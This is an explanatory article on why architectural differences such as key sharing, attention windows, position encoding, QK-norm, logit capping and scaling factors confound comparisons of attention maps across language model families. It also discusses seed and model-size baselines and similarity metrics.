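# How architectural differences confound comparisons of attention across language model families

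## What is an attention map, and what makes comparing two model families hard?

Most large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer predicts how a text continues, and it uses an operation called attention to carry information from earlier parts of the text to later ones. For each position in the text, attention produces a set of weights over that position and the ones before it. Researchers can display these weights as a grid, called an attention map, which makes attention one of the few parts of a language model that they can read as a picture. They have used these maps to study how a model resolves a pronoun or copies a name, and to ask whether models from different developers work similarly inside.

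That last use is hard because model families do not all compute attention in the same way. A model family is a set of models that one developer releases under one name, such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. Two grids can differ because the models solve a problem differently or because their developers chose different settings for the attention operation, and you cannot tell which from the grids alone.

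### From text to weights

A tokenizer first splits a language model's input text into tokens, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary, such as whole words, word fragments and punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions, then a second step processes each position separately. The attention step consists of several heads that run in parallel, each with its own learned weights. Gemma 2 27B, a mid-sized model from 2024, has vectors of 4,608 numbers, 46 layers and 32 heads in each layer.

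Take one head, and write x(i) for the vector at position i. The head multiplies x(i) by three learned matrices to get a query q(i), a key k(i) and a value v(i). Roughly, the query encodes what position i needs, the key encodes what a position has to offer, and the value is the content that a position passes on. The head then computes:

s(i, j) = c × [q(i) · k(j)]

A(i, j) = exp s(i, j) / [exp s(i, 1) + exp s(i, 2) + … + exp s(i, i)]

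o(i) = O [A(i, 1) v(1) + A(i, 2) v(2) + … + A(i, i) v(i)]

Here q(i) · k(j) is the dot product of the query and key, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. The original design sets the constant scaling factor c to 1/√d, where d is the head width, the number of entries in a query or key. The result s(i, j) is the attention logit of position i for position j. The second line is the softmax, which turns the logits into positive weights that add up to 1. In the third line, the head uses these weights to take a weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by another learned matrix, O, and adds the result to the model's vector at position i.

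The sums stop at i because the causal mask gives no weight to later positions. This prevents the model from using the next token while it learns to predict it.

Suppose the third token of a text has logits of 2, 1 and 0 for the first, second and third tokens. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same weights, because the weights depend only on the differences between logits. Each additional difference of 1 between two logits multiplies the ratio of their weights by 2.72.

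The attention map of a head is the matrix A, with one row like this for every position. Each row adds up to 1, and everything above the diagonal is zero. For a text of 1,000 tokens, Gemma 2 27B produces 1,472 such maps, one per head, each with about half a million weights that can be nonzero. These are too many to read one by one, so surveys such as *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) sort them into recurring types. Some heads attend mostly to the last few tokens, near the diagonal, some attend at a fixed distance, and some follow grammatical structure. In others, nearly every position attends to the same token, often the first.

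### What a map leaves out

The map contains A and nothing else from the third line of the formula. A weight of 0.67 means that two thirds of the mixture comes from one token's value. If that value is close to the zero vector, the head writes almost nothing from it, and the map looks the same either way. Or suppose two earlier tokens happen to have identical values. The head could then move all its weight from one to the other, which would change the map visibly and the model's output not at all. (Brunner and colleagues made the general version of this point in 2020, when they showed that a head's output does not always determine its attention weights.)

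An attention map also doesn't show what information each position holds. In the upper layers, the vector at a position describes more than the token there, because earlier layers have already mixed in information from other positions. Weight on the column labelled "Paris" in layer 30 is therefore attention to whatever the model has gathered at that position by then.

One partial remedy is to weight each entry of the map by how much the head writes. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) multiply each attention weight by the length of the vector O v(j), the contribution that position j would make at full weight. For 85 documents, they added up the attention that each token receives across all heads of the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B. They also measured each token's influence directly, as how strongly the model's output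 reacts to a small change in that token's input vector. The rank correlation between total attention and influence was 0.635 with the weighting and 0.534 without it. The weighting therefore adds information that the plain map lacks, but the weighted totals still track influence only moderately well. Because these totals pool every head, they do not show how well a single head's map would do.

### Measuring the difference between two maps

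Studies that compare maps mostly report one of three numbers, and the numbers can disagree.

Cosine similarity treats two rows, or two whole maps, as lists of numbers. It multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the Euclidean lengths of both lists. For attention weights, the result lies between 0 (no overlap) and 1 (identical proportions). The row above (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with a flatter row (0.51, 0.31, 0.19) and 0.35 with its own mirror image (0.09, 0.24, 0.67).

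Attention entropy, −Σ A ln A over the row, measures how widely a head spreads its weight. The example row has an entropy of 0.83 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or 1.20 bits (the unit for base-2 logarithms). Entropy is 0 when all the weight is on one token and 1.10 nats when it is spread evenly over three. The flatter row has an entropy of 1.02 nats, a clear change that barely affected cosine similarity. The mirror image has the same entropy as the original, 0.83 nats, because entropy does not depend on which tokens receive the weight.

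Entropy also depends on the order of averaging. Suppose two heads each put all their weight on a single token, but on different tokens. The average of their entropies is 0, but the entropy of their averaged map is 0.69 nats. Researchers can report either value as "the entropy of the layer", so readers can learn little from a figure without knowing its unit and whether it describes single heads or an aggregate.

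Attention mass, the simplest of the three, is the total weight that falls on a chosen set of tokens. In the example, the first two tokens receive a mass of 0.91. Attention mass is easy to interpret, but it depends on which tokens are chosen, and when comparing two models, the set has to mean the same thing in both.

### Lining up tokens and heads

Model families often split the same text into different tokens. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of 256,128 entries and Qwen3 has about 151,000, so the same paragraph can become 90 tokens in one model and 100 in another. The two attention maps then have different sizes, and cosine similarity between them is undefined.

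Entropy and mass can still be computed, which is arguably worse, because a tokenizer can change them without any change in what the head does. If another tokenizer splits the first token of the example row into two pieces that share its weight equally, the row becomes 0.33, 0.33, 0.24, 0.09. Its entropy rises from 0.83 to 1.29 nats, though the head attends to the same text as before.

*Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026), a study of how capital letters affect attention, faced this problem because changing a word's case alters how tokenizers split it, to a degree that varies by model. The study grouped its models by three kinds of tokenizer. Attention mass shifted in the same direction in all three groups, but by different amounts, with the largest average gain, 0.626 percentage points, under byte-level byte-pair encoding. A result like this supports a claim about direction across families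 much more strongly than a claim that one family reacts more than another.

The usual fix is to merge the pieces of each word by summing their columns, since attention to any piece is attention to the word, and averaging their rows. Maiorca and colleagues instead compare models at the character level. They copy each token's score to every character in the token, remove the average trend along the document, and then compare the models by rank. This works for any pair of tokenizers, but copying does not preserve total attention. In the example above, the characters of the split word would score 0.33 instead of 0.67.

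Researchers also need to handle special tokens carefully. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), text for Gemma 3 models must start with a beginning-of-sequence token, which the user has to add explicitly. If a researcher forgets it, an ordinary word takes the first position, which receives a large share of the attention weight in many heads.

Heads are also hard to match across models. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so shuffling the heads within a layer, along with their matrices, would not change the model's behavior. The numbering of heads is therefore arbitrary, and head 5 in one model does not correspond to head 5 in another. Layers often do not correspond either, since models differ in how many they have. Maiorca and colleagues write that heads of different models "have no correspondence".

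*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) illustrates how much layer and head numbers can differ between models. The study planted a signal at one word in a list and looked for heads whose attention from the end of the prompt changed in response. In Qwen3-4B, it found heads 29 and 31 at layer 24, about two thirds of the way through the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, it found head 24 at layer 17, a little over halfway through, and in Gemma 3 12B, it found heads 1 and 11 at layer 29, about three fifths of the way through.

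Researchers get around this in several ways, all with drawbacks. Maiorca and colleagues average heads into ten bins by relative depth, which makes models comparable but loses information about individual heads. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), a study of subject-verb agreement across languages, selects heads by function instead. It swaps activations between two runs of a model, ranks heads by how much the swap changes the result, and keeps the top 20. It then computes similarities between languages within each model and compares only those scores across models, not the positions of the heads.

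If we pair each head with the head in the other model that has the most similar map, the similarity of the best pairs is poor evidence that the models work alike. With more than a thousand candidates, some match will look good by chance.

### Confounds

Suppose a researcher has solved all of this and finds that maps from a Llama model and a Gemma model differ. She would like to draw a conclusion about the mechanism, which is the computation that causes a behaviour. Identifying a mechanism requires intervening on the model, not just looking at a map. A confound is another factor that varies with the one under study and could produce the observed difference by itself. The design of attention is a confound here because it changes whenever the family changes.

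*Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (2026) tried to recover a model's family from a behavioural fingerprint. Eleven of its first twelve models shared one of two closely related vocabularies, so family and tokenizer "were the same variable" and no analysis could have separated them. The study then expanded to nineteen models with seven groups of tokenizers, and in this larger set shared family predicted agreement better than shared tokenizer did. Another confound remained, because recurrent models, which don't use attention, resembled each other, but there were only four of them, from two families, and the hybrid model that would have made an informative test failed to load.

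Design choices do not all confound in the same way, and it helps to keep three cases apart.

An architectural difference can make two heads' attention maps look completely different even when both heads output almost nothing. OpenAI's gpt-oss models add a learned term to the softmax denominator, so a head that finds no useful information can give the real tokens very little weight. In Llama, the weights must add up to 1, so a head in the same situation often puts most of its weight on the first token. That token's value vector tends to be small, which keeps the head's output small too.

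In other cases, an architectural choice changes the mechanisms a model learns, and the attention maps differ as a result. Sharing keys among heads would in many cases still allow the same computation as separate keys, but training may divide the work among the heads differently. Developers' own tests do not establish how often this happens. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2024) compares two versions of the 9B model, with and without shared keys, and reports average benchmark scores of 50.8 and 50.3. Such close scores help a developer decide whether to share keys to reduce memory use, but the two versions could still have either similar or quite different internal mechanisms.

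Finally, an architectural choice can make a computation impossible for a head. If a head can see only the latest 1,024 tokens, no amount of training will let it retrieve a name from 5,000 tokens back. The model may still retrieve the name through other layers. But a researcher who counts heads with long-range attention will find fewer in such a model, partly because the architecture ruled them out before training began.

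One setting can have more than one of these effects. For example, an attention window keeps tokens from attending to distant ones in the layers that use it, and it may also change what the other layers learn to do.

### How the families differ

The table covers the settings that matter most for maps, each of which has its own section later. In multi-head attention (MHA), every query head has its own keys and values, while in grouped-query attention (GQA), several query heads share one set. Global layers attend to all earlier tokens, and local layers attend only to a sliding window of recent ones. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) rotates queries and keys by angles that grow with position, at rates set by a constant called the base. QK-norm rescales queries and keys to a standard size before the dot product. A cap, or logit soft-capping, squashes logits so they cannot exceed a set value.

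Architecture changes between generations of a family and sometimes between sizes, so each row is for a specific model. The number after GQA is how many query heads share one set of keys, and d is the head width.

| Model | Key sharing | Window pattern | Position encoding | QK-norm | Cap | Scaling factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | MHA | all global | RoPE on a quarter of each head | no | none | 1/√d |
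| Llama 2 7B | MHA | all global | RoPE | no | none | 1/√d |
| Llama 3 8B | GQA, 4 | all global | RoPE | no | none | 1/√d |
| Mistral 7B (v0.1) | GQA, 4 | all local, 4,096 | RoPE | no | none | 1/√d |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | GQA, 4 | all global | RoPE | no | none | 1/√d |
| Gemma 2 27B | GQA, 2 | 1 local to 1 global, 4,096 | RoPE | no | 50 | 1/√144 (d = 128) |
| Gemma 3 27B | GQA, 2 | 5 local to 1 global, 1,024 | RoPE, base 10,000 local, 1 million global | yes | none | 1/√168 (d = 128) |
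| Gemma 4 31B | GQA, 2 local, 8 global | 5 local to 1 global, 1,024 | as Gemma 3, but on a quarter of each global head | yes | none | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GQA, 7 | all global | RoPE | no | none | 1/√d |
| Qwen3 8B | GQA, 4 | all global | RoPE | yes | none | 1/√d |
| OLMo 2 7B | MHA | all global | RoPE | yes | none | 1/√d |
| OLMo 3 7B | MHA | 3 local to 1 global, 4,096 | RoPE, with YaRN on global layers | yes | none | 1/√d before YaRN |
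| gpt-oss-20b | GQA, 8 | 1 local to 1 global, 128 | RoPE with YaRN | no | none | 1/√d before YaRN |

YaRN is a method for extending RoPE to longer texts that also rescales the logits somewhat. Pythia is a series of research models from the non-profit EleutherAI, and OLMo is an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI.

The Gemma rows come from Google's own reports and code, with details taken from configuration files. The key sharing, layer pattern and QK-norm entries for Llama 3, Mistral Small 3.1, Qwen3, OLMo and gpt-oss come from Sebastian Raschka, who maintains a public gallery of 111 model architectures.

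Secondary sources and configuration files can both be wrong. Raschka's generally careful survey article lists Gemma 2 among the models with QK-norm, but the Gemma Team describes a cap of 50 for Gemma 2, and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* states that QK-norm replaced the cap in Gemma 3. The published configuration file for Gemma 2 9B originally derived the scaling factor from 224, the model's width divided by its number of heads. In *9B*, a correction submitted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, danielhanchen changed the number to 256, the head width. Code that used the old file made every logit about 7 percent too large. Gemma 2 27B does use width divided by number of heads, which is 144 in a copy of its configuration on Hugging Face, while its head width is 128.

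Gemma 4 is the least conventional model in the table. Google's *Source code for maxtext.models.gemma4* sets the scaling factor to 1 and relies on QK-norm to control the size of the logits. A copy of the 31B model's configuration on Hugging Face shows 32 query heads that share 16 sets of keys in local layers and 4 in global ones, and Raschka confirms these counts in *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes another change that the table doesn't show. In the global layers of all but the two smallest models, the keys are also used as values, so what attracts attention and what the head then writes come from the same vector.

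The table contains 71 pairs of models from different families, and 60 of them differ in two or more columns. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 27B differ in five of the six. A researcher who finds different attention maps in those two models has at least five possible explanations before she considers a difference in mechanism, and she can't choose among them from the comparison alone.

The exceptions are mostly among Llama, Qwen and later Mistral models. The only design difference between Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B is QK-norm, but comparing them doesn't isolate its effect well. Qwen3 8B has 36 layers to Llama's 32, and the two models have different vocabularies and training data. Raschka notes that such factors can matter at least as much as architecture for how good a model is, and there is no obvious reason why they wouldn't affect attention maps too.

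Comparing models within one family doesn't avoid the problem, because architecture varies there too. Mistral 7B had a window in every layer, and Mistral Small 3.1 has none. According to Raschka, Mistral Large 3 uses a third scheme, which compresses keys and values before storing them. OLMo 2 has separate keys for every head at 7B and shared keys at 32B. In Qwen3 Next, three out of four layers have no softmax attention, and so no attention map to compare. Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B differ in five columns of the table, as many as Llama 3 and Gemma 3 do, so the name "Gemma" alone doesn't identify the architecture a paper studied.

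## How much do attention maps vary when only the random seed or the model size changes?

Suppose a map from a Llama model and a map from a Gemma model have a cosine similarity of 0.7. To judge whether that is low, you need to know how similar the maps would be if Meta had trained the same Llama model twice, changing only the random seed. The seed determines the initial weights and often the order of the training data. Architecture, tokenizer and data could not explain a difference between the two runs' maps, because they would be the same in both. If maps from two families differ no more than maps from two such runs, the difference does not need to be explained by anything about the families.

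### Training the same model fifty times

To measure this variation, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 1,210 small GPT-style transformers in 26 configurations. Twenty-four of the configurations combine 2, 4 or 8 layers with 8 or 16 heads per layer, using one of two optimizers, with or without feed-forward blocks. They trained each of these with 50 seeds. The other two configurations are versions of GPT-2 small (12 layers, 124 million parameters), with 5 seeds each.

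Since head numbers are arbitrary, the researchers first had to match heads between runs. They took one head from one run and proceeded as follows:

1. Give both runs the same prompt, and compute the cosine similarity between the head's map and the map of every head in the same layer of the other run.
2. Average each of these similarities over 100 prompts.
3. Keep the highest average, which belongs to the best match.
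4. Do the same with every other run, and average the best scores.

The result is the stability of head h:

stability(h) = mean over runs [ max over heads g [ mean over prompts p of cos(A_h(p), A_g(p)) ] ]

In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, the average stability was about 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. Other configurations showed a similar dip. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was 40 to 80 percent of the way through the model, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models.

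The score of 1.0 is weaker evidence of reproducibility than it seems. Bali and colleagues compared heads within a single model and found that those in the early and late layers closely resembled their neighbours, while those in the middle layers were more distinct. If all eight heads in a layer have nearly the same map, any of them will match any head in the other run, so a high score there need not mean that training reproduced eight separate heads.

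The unstable heads also appear to contribute to the model's predictions. The researchers switched off heads one at a time and measured how much worse the model predicted text. The correlations with stability were small and noisy, but in later layers the less stable heads tended to matter more.

Stability also fell sharply with prompt length in a test that cut the same 20 prompts to between 5 and 50 words. Bali and colleagues attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens in longer prompts, but part of the drop is probably an arithmetic effect of length. If one head attends only to the current token and another only to the previous one, their maps agree only in the first row, because the first token can attend only to itself. Their cosine similarity for a prompt of n tokens is therefore 1/n, or 0.2 for 5 tokens and 0.02 for 50. The main experiment used prompts of roughly 15 to 80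 tokens, so agreement between two runs might well fall below 0.70 on a long document.

The training algorithm, which tables of architectures don't list, also affected how similar the maps were. Half of the configurations used Adam, and half used AdamW, which adds weight decay, shrinking every weight slightly at each training step. AdamW made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all models without the second step, though it barely changed how well the models predicted text. Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, but the correlation ranged from −0.03 to −0.84 among the 8-layer configurations. A plausible reason is that larger queries produce larger logits and so sharper maps, in which a small difference in where attention peaks becomes a large difference in attention weights.

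The runs agreed better on the residual stream, the vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. This suggests that different sets of heads can add up to similar results. However, the researchers compared the residual streams using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how much two models agree on which inputs are similar. CKA scores are not on the same scale as cosine similarities between maps. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA is also biased, giving even unrelated representations a positive score that rises as the vectors get wider relative to the number of samples.

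All of these models have an old design that adds position vectors to the input instead of using RoPE, gives every head its own keys, and has no windows or logit caps. The study shows that changing only the seed can change attention maps a great deal, but we can't use 0.70 as a baseline for Gemma 3.

### The best match flatters

Step 3 of the procedure keeps the best of many candidates, so chance matches inflate the score. When Bali and colleagues let a head match any head in any layer, scores rose slightly, "simply due to the larger candidate pool". The same problem affects their finding that the gap between layers is somewhat smaller with 16 heads per layer than with 8, since 16 heads offer twice as many candidates.

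Gröger and colleagues work out the size of the effect for a similar practice, in which researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best score. If scores between unrelated layers have mean μ and a spread of about σ, the expected best of M scores is at most

μ + C σ √(ln M)

where C is a constant. The bound grows slowly, but it keeps growing. Suppose that similarities between unrelated heads follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of 8 independent candidates then scores 0.64 on average, the best of 300 about 0.79, and the best of 1,000 about 0.82. Real heads are not independent, which reduces the effective number of candidates, but a model with more heads still has an advantage in this kind of comparison.

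To correct for this, they shuffle the samples so that one model's representation of an input is paired with the other model's representation of a different input. They repeat the whole search, including taking the maximum, on many such shuffles, and count the real score only to the extent that it exceeds the shuffled scores. After this correction, much of the reported convergence between large models disappeared on measures of overall similarity, but the models still agreed about which inputs are close neighbours.

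The same test could work for attention maps, with maps for different texts of equal length. (Heads that always attend to the previous token would still match almost perfectly, because their maps hardly depend on the text. The shuffled baseline would therefore isolate agreement about the text from agreement about position.)

### Same time, different place

Another way to avoid pairing heads is to define a type of head by what its map looks like and then search for it in each run. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, did this for heads that attend to the previous token. For each head, he averaged the weight that every token after the first gives to the token just before it:

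R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n−1)] / (n − 1)

Trott scored attention heads on how much they attend to the previous token, with a perfect previous-token head scoring 1. The scores cover nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 16 points during training. The seeds come from *PolyPythias* (2025), a project that added 45 training runs to the original Pythia models.

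The heads appeared at nearly the same time in every run. The highest score in each model began to rise at around 1,000 training steps, after about 2 billion tokens. The curves of this score over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. These correlations somewhat overstate the similarity, because any two curves that start low and rise once will correlate strongly. The similar onset is stronger evidence that the heads develop alike across runs.

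The location of previous-token heads was much less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest ones were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across sizes, these heads were somewhat more common in the middle layers, but their relative depth varied. So if a study finds them one layer apart in two families, the difference is no larger than a change of seed can produce in a single model.

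Larger models developed these heads earlier and more steeply, and their best heads reached higher scores. That may be a real effect of size, but Trott's measure is the maximum over all heads in a model, and larger Pythia models have more heads, so some of the increase in peak scores could come from the same bias that affects best-match scores. Trott also notes that he looked only at attention and did not test what the heads contribute to predictions. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) also found similar onsets in Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M for a less mechanical kind of head, which seems to help with ambiguous words.

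### Small and large models of one family

Most measurements of how attention varies with model size come from research on saving memory. While a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which take up a lot of memory when the text is long. *SmallKV* (Zhao, Peng et al., 2025) uses the attention of a small model to decide which stored entries a large model can do without. This only works if the two models attend to similar tokens.

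One study compares accumulated attention, the total weight each token receives, which is the sum of its column in the attention map. It matched each head in Qwen2-7B to the most similar head in Qwen2-0.5B, and the matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.947. Across 200 texts, 78 percent of the matches were above 0.9. When all the heads in each model were added together for one passage, the similarity was 0.96 between Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-0.5B, but only 0.69 between Qwen2-7B and a Llama 3 model with a billion parameters.

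Accumulated attention can be similar for heads with very different maps, because it ignores which position the weight comes from. In the earlier example, one head attends only to the current token and the other only to the previous one. In a text of 100 tokens, their maps have a cosine similarity of 0.01. But the column sums of both maps are almost all 1, so their accumulated attention has a similarity of 0.99.

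SmallKV also reports similarities for other pairs of models and other texts. It leaves out the first few tokens because they receive so much attention weight that including them can raise the similarity to 0.99.

| Models | Text | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 0.5B and 7B | BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 0.85 |
| Qwen2 0.5B and 7B | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.85 |
| Qwen2 0.5B and 7B | MMLU (exam questions) | 0.98 |
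| Qwen2 7B and 72B | BBH | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B and 14B | BBH | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 0.6B and 8B | BBH | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B | BBH | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 7B | BBH | 0.56 |

Changing only the text moves the similarity between the same two Qwen2 models from 0.85 to 0.98. In conversations, the similarity between a small and a large model fell from 0.82 in the first turn to 0.78 in the fifth. A single similarity score for a pair of models therefore means little without the text used to measure it.

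*IAM* (Zhao, Li and Zhao, 2025), a related project, compares whole maps instead of column sums. The best matches between Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-72B had an average similarity of 0.954, but these matches are far from one-to-one. When the researchers matched the 5,120 heads of Qwen2-72B to those of Qwen2-0.5B, one head in the smaller model was the most frequent match for more than 1,200 of them. A high average can evidently come from a few generic maps that resemble many others.

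IAM also includes a more demanding test, in which the large model runs with its own maps replaced by their best matches from a smaller one. Replacing the maps in either of the first two blocks of eight layers reduced Qwen2-72B's MMLU score to 0.57 or lower, while replacing those in any one later block left it between 0.68 and 0.83. Replacing layers from the last one backward worked better than starting with those whose maps were most similar, so similarity was a poor guide to whether one map could replace another. The researchers suspect that errors introduced early accumulate through the later layers.

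Results are more consistent across model sizes when heads are counted by function. In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the outputs of heads, not their attention maps, to find the heads involved in different kinds of reasoning. They counted 59 heads for arithmetic and 139 for inference in Llama 3.1 8B, and 35 and 98 in Llama 3.2 3B. The larger model has about 1,000 heads and the smaller one about 670, so in both models 5 to 6 percent of heads were involved in arithmetic and 14 to 15 percent in inference.

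### Why the gap between families is not a measure of architecture

The Llama and Qwen models differ in architecture, training data and tokenizer, and any of these differences could explain the drop in similarity from 0.96 to 0.69. SmallKV suggests that models within a family agree because they share an architecture, learn from similar text, and are sometimes trained to imitate larger models. Imitation probably helps to explain the 0.98 for the two Llama models, since Meta made Llama 3.2 1B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B and then training it on the outputs of larger Llama models.

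Attention design is one of the less obvious explanations for the difference between these maps. Of the settings in the earlier table, the two models differ only in how many query heads share a set of keys, which is four in Llama 3.2 1B and seven in Qwen2-7B. They also have smaller differences, such as the RoPE base, that might matter. Still, the comparison shows that maps can diverge considerably between models with similar attention designs.

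Researchers also have to align the two models' tokens. For Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2-72B, the IAM researchers used the longest common subsequence, the longest list of tokens that appear in the same order in both tokenized versions of the text. They found an average best-match similarity of 0.568. This method leaves out tokens that aren't in the common list, so the score depends partly on where the two tokenizers agree.

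None of these cross-family figures has a seed baseline. Developers usually release only one run of each model, so outsiders cannot tell how much a second Qwen2-7B would differ from the first. The 0.70 from Bali and colleagues is not a suitable baseline for SmallKV's 0.69, despite being close to it, because it describes the whole maps of single heads. SmallKV's figure describes column sums added over all heads, where differences between seeds should largely average out. A useful baseline needs the same measure on comparable text. Maiorca and colleagues provide one for their comparison of 67 models, using ten runs of Pythia-410M that differ only in their seed. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the variation itself by training 26 comparable models with about 7 billion parameters and reusing the same initial weights wherever the architecture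 allows it.

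## What do the scaling factor and logit soft-capping do to a map?

The scaling factor, which differs between model families, is a single number that a head multiplies every dot product by before the softmax. Right after this scaling, Gemma 2 applies logit soft-capping, a fixed curve that squashes large logits. Both act only on the logits, so their direct effect on a map is easy to calculate. How much they matter in a trained model is harder to determine, because training adjusts the weights around them.

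### Why heads divide by the square root of their width

At the start of training, the entries of a query and a key are roughly independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The product of two entries then has variance 1. The dot product adds up d of these products, where d is the head width, so it has variance d and a typical size of √d. With a head width of 128, that is about 11, and two dot products would typically differ by about 16. A difference of 16 makes one weight nearly 9 million times the other, so almost all the weight would go to one token, chosen by chance. Small changes to the logits would then barely change the weights, so the gradients for training would be very small. Dividing by √d brings the typical size back to 1 for any width. *TabICLv2* (2026), a paper about a transformer for tables of data, also describes the factor as a guard against dot products that grow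 with dimension.

The attention temperature is the overall number by which a head divides its logits before the softmax. The example row from the first section had logits of 2, 1 and 0 and weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the temperature halves the logits to 1, 0.5 and 0, and the weights become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, which is the flatter row from that section. Halving the temperature instead gives logits of 4, 2 and 0 and weights of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and the entropy falls from the original row's 0.83 nats to 0.44.

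Dividing the logits by T raises the ratio between any two attention weights to the power 1/T, which never changes their order. Temperature therefore cannot explain why two heads that receive the same inputs rank the tokens in a row differently. It is a good candidate when the heads rank the tokens identically and differ only in entropy.

### A constant factor can move into the weights

Several developers use a scaling factor other than 1/√d. Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B use 1/√144 and 1/√168, as the first section's table shows, although both have a head width of 128. In both models' configuration files on Hugging Face, the number under the square root is the model's width divided by its number of heads. For the same queries and keys, these factors make the logits about 6 and 13 percent smaller than 1/√128 would.

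Maximal update parametrization (muP), a method for transferring training settings from small models to large ones, divides the query-key dot product by the head width d instead of √d. The rationale is that training makes queries and keys correlated, and the dot product of correlated vectors grows in proportion to d. IBM's Granite models read the scaling factor from a separate entry in the configuration file, so it need not depend on head width.

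None of these constants limits what a head can compute. Write W_Q and W_K for the matrices that produce queries and keys, so that the logit is

s(i, j) = c × [W_Q x(i)] · [W_K x(j)]

Now replace the factor c with some other positive constant c′, and multiply every entry of W_Q by c/c′. The new logit is

c′ × [(c/c′) W_Q x(i)] · [W_K x(j)] = c × [W_Q x(i)] · [W_K x(j)] = s(i, j)

Every logit stays the same, and so does every map. RoPE does not interfere, because rotating and scaling a vector gives the same result in either order. In models with QK-norm, which resets the length of the queries, the learned multipliers that follow the normalization can absorb the constant.

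The number 168 in Gemma 3 27B's scaling factor doesn't show that its maps are flatter than those of a model that divides by √128, because its query weights may be larger. Even changing the scaling factor from 1/√128 to 1/128, which shrinks every logit by a factor of about 11 with the same weights, doesn't change which maps a model can produce.

The scaling factor c does affect training. From the same random initial weights, a smaller c gives flatter maps at the first step. The Adam optimizer changes each weight by an amount that depends mostly on the learning rate and hardly on the size of the gradient, so halving c also roughly halves the effect of each step on the logits. This is a bit like lowering the learning rate for queries and keys alone.

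An older experiment at Nvidia, reported in *Methods of Improving LLM Training Stability* (Rybakov, Chrzanowski and colleagues, 2024), shows this effect. The researchers trained a model with 830 million parameters at increasingly high learning rates until training failed. The standard version trained successfully at 0.006 and failed at 0.008, while a version with halved logits trained successfully at 0.008 and failed at 0.02. The two versions can represent exactly the same functions, so the difference comes from the path that training took. The researchers recorded whether training succeeded and did not examine attention maps, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the constant changes a finished model's maps.

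YaRN, a method for extending RoPE to longer texts, scales the logits indirectly. It multiplies the sines and cosines that rotate the queries and keys by an extra number, and the code that Hugging Face (2024) published for Gemma 2 includes the general mechanism for this. Because the queries and keys are both scaled, the logits are multiplied by the square of that number. YaRN's usual value for an s-fold extension is 0.1 ln s + 1. For a fourfold extension, that is 1.14, which makes the logits 1.30 times as large and raises the top weight in the example row from 0.67 to 0.74.

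This number is also a constant, so the weights could absorb it. But developers introduce it after most of the training, when the query weights have adapted to the old temperature. Unless later training reverses the change, the extended model has sharper maps than the original, even on short texts. A researcher comparing a base model with its long-context version should expect some difference for this reason alone.

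### A factor that depends on length cannot

Suppose one token has a logit 5 higher than all the others, which are equal. Under the standard softmax, its weight shrinks as the text gets longer, because the other tokens together take a larger share. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, points out that the largest weight approaches zero as the number of tokens grows. To counter this, Nakanishi proposes multiplying the logits by s ln n, where n is the number of tokens and s is a learned parameter. The table shows the favoured token's weight under both rules, with s chosen so that they agree at 100 tokens.

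| Tokens | Weight with a fixed gap of 5 | Weight with a gap that grows with ln n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 0.73 |

Query weights cannot absorb the factor ln n, because a head uses the same matrix at every position. In the first layer of a RoPE model, for example, a given word enters as the same vector at position 100 and at position 10,000, and RoPE rotates its query without changing its length. To reproduce the factor, the query would have to be twice as long at position 10,000, which a fixed matrix cannot achieve. In later layers, the vectors may carry some information about position, so a model could learn an approximation, but it might not hold beyond the sequence lengths in the training data.

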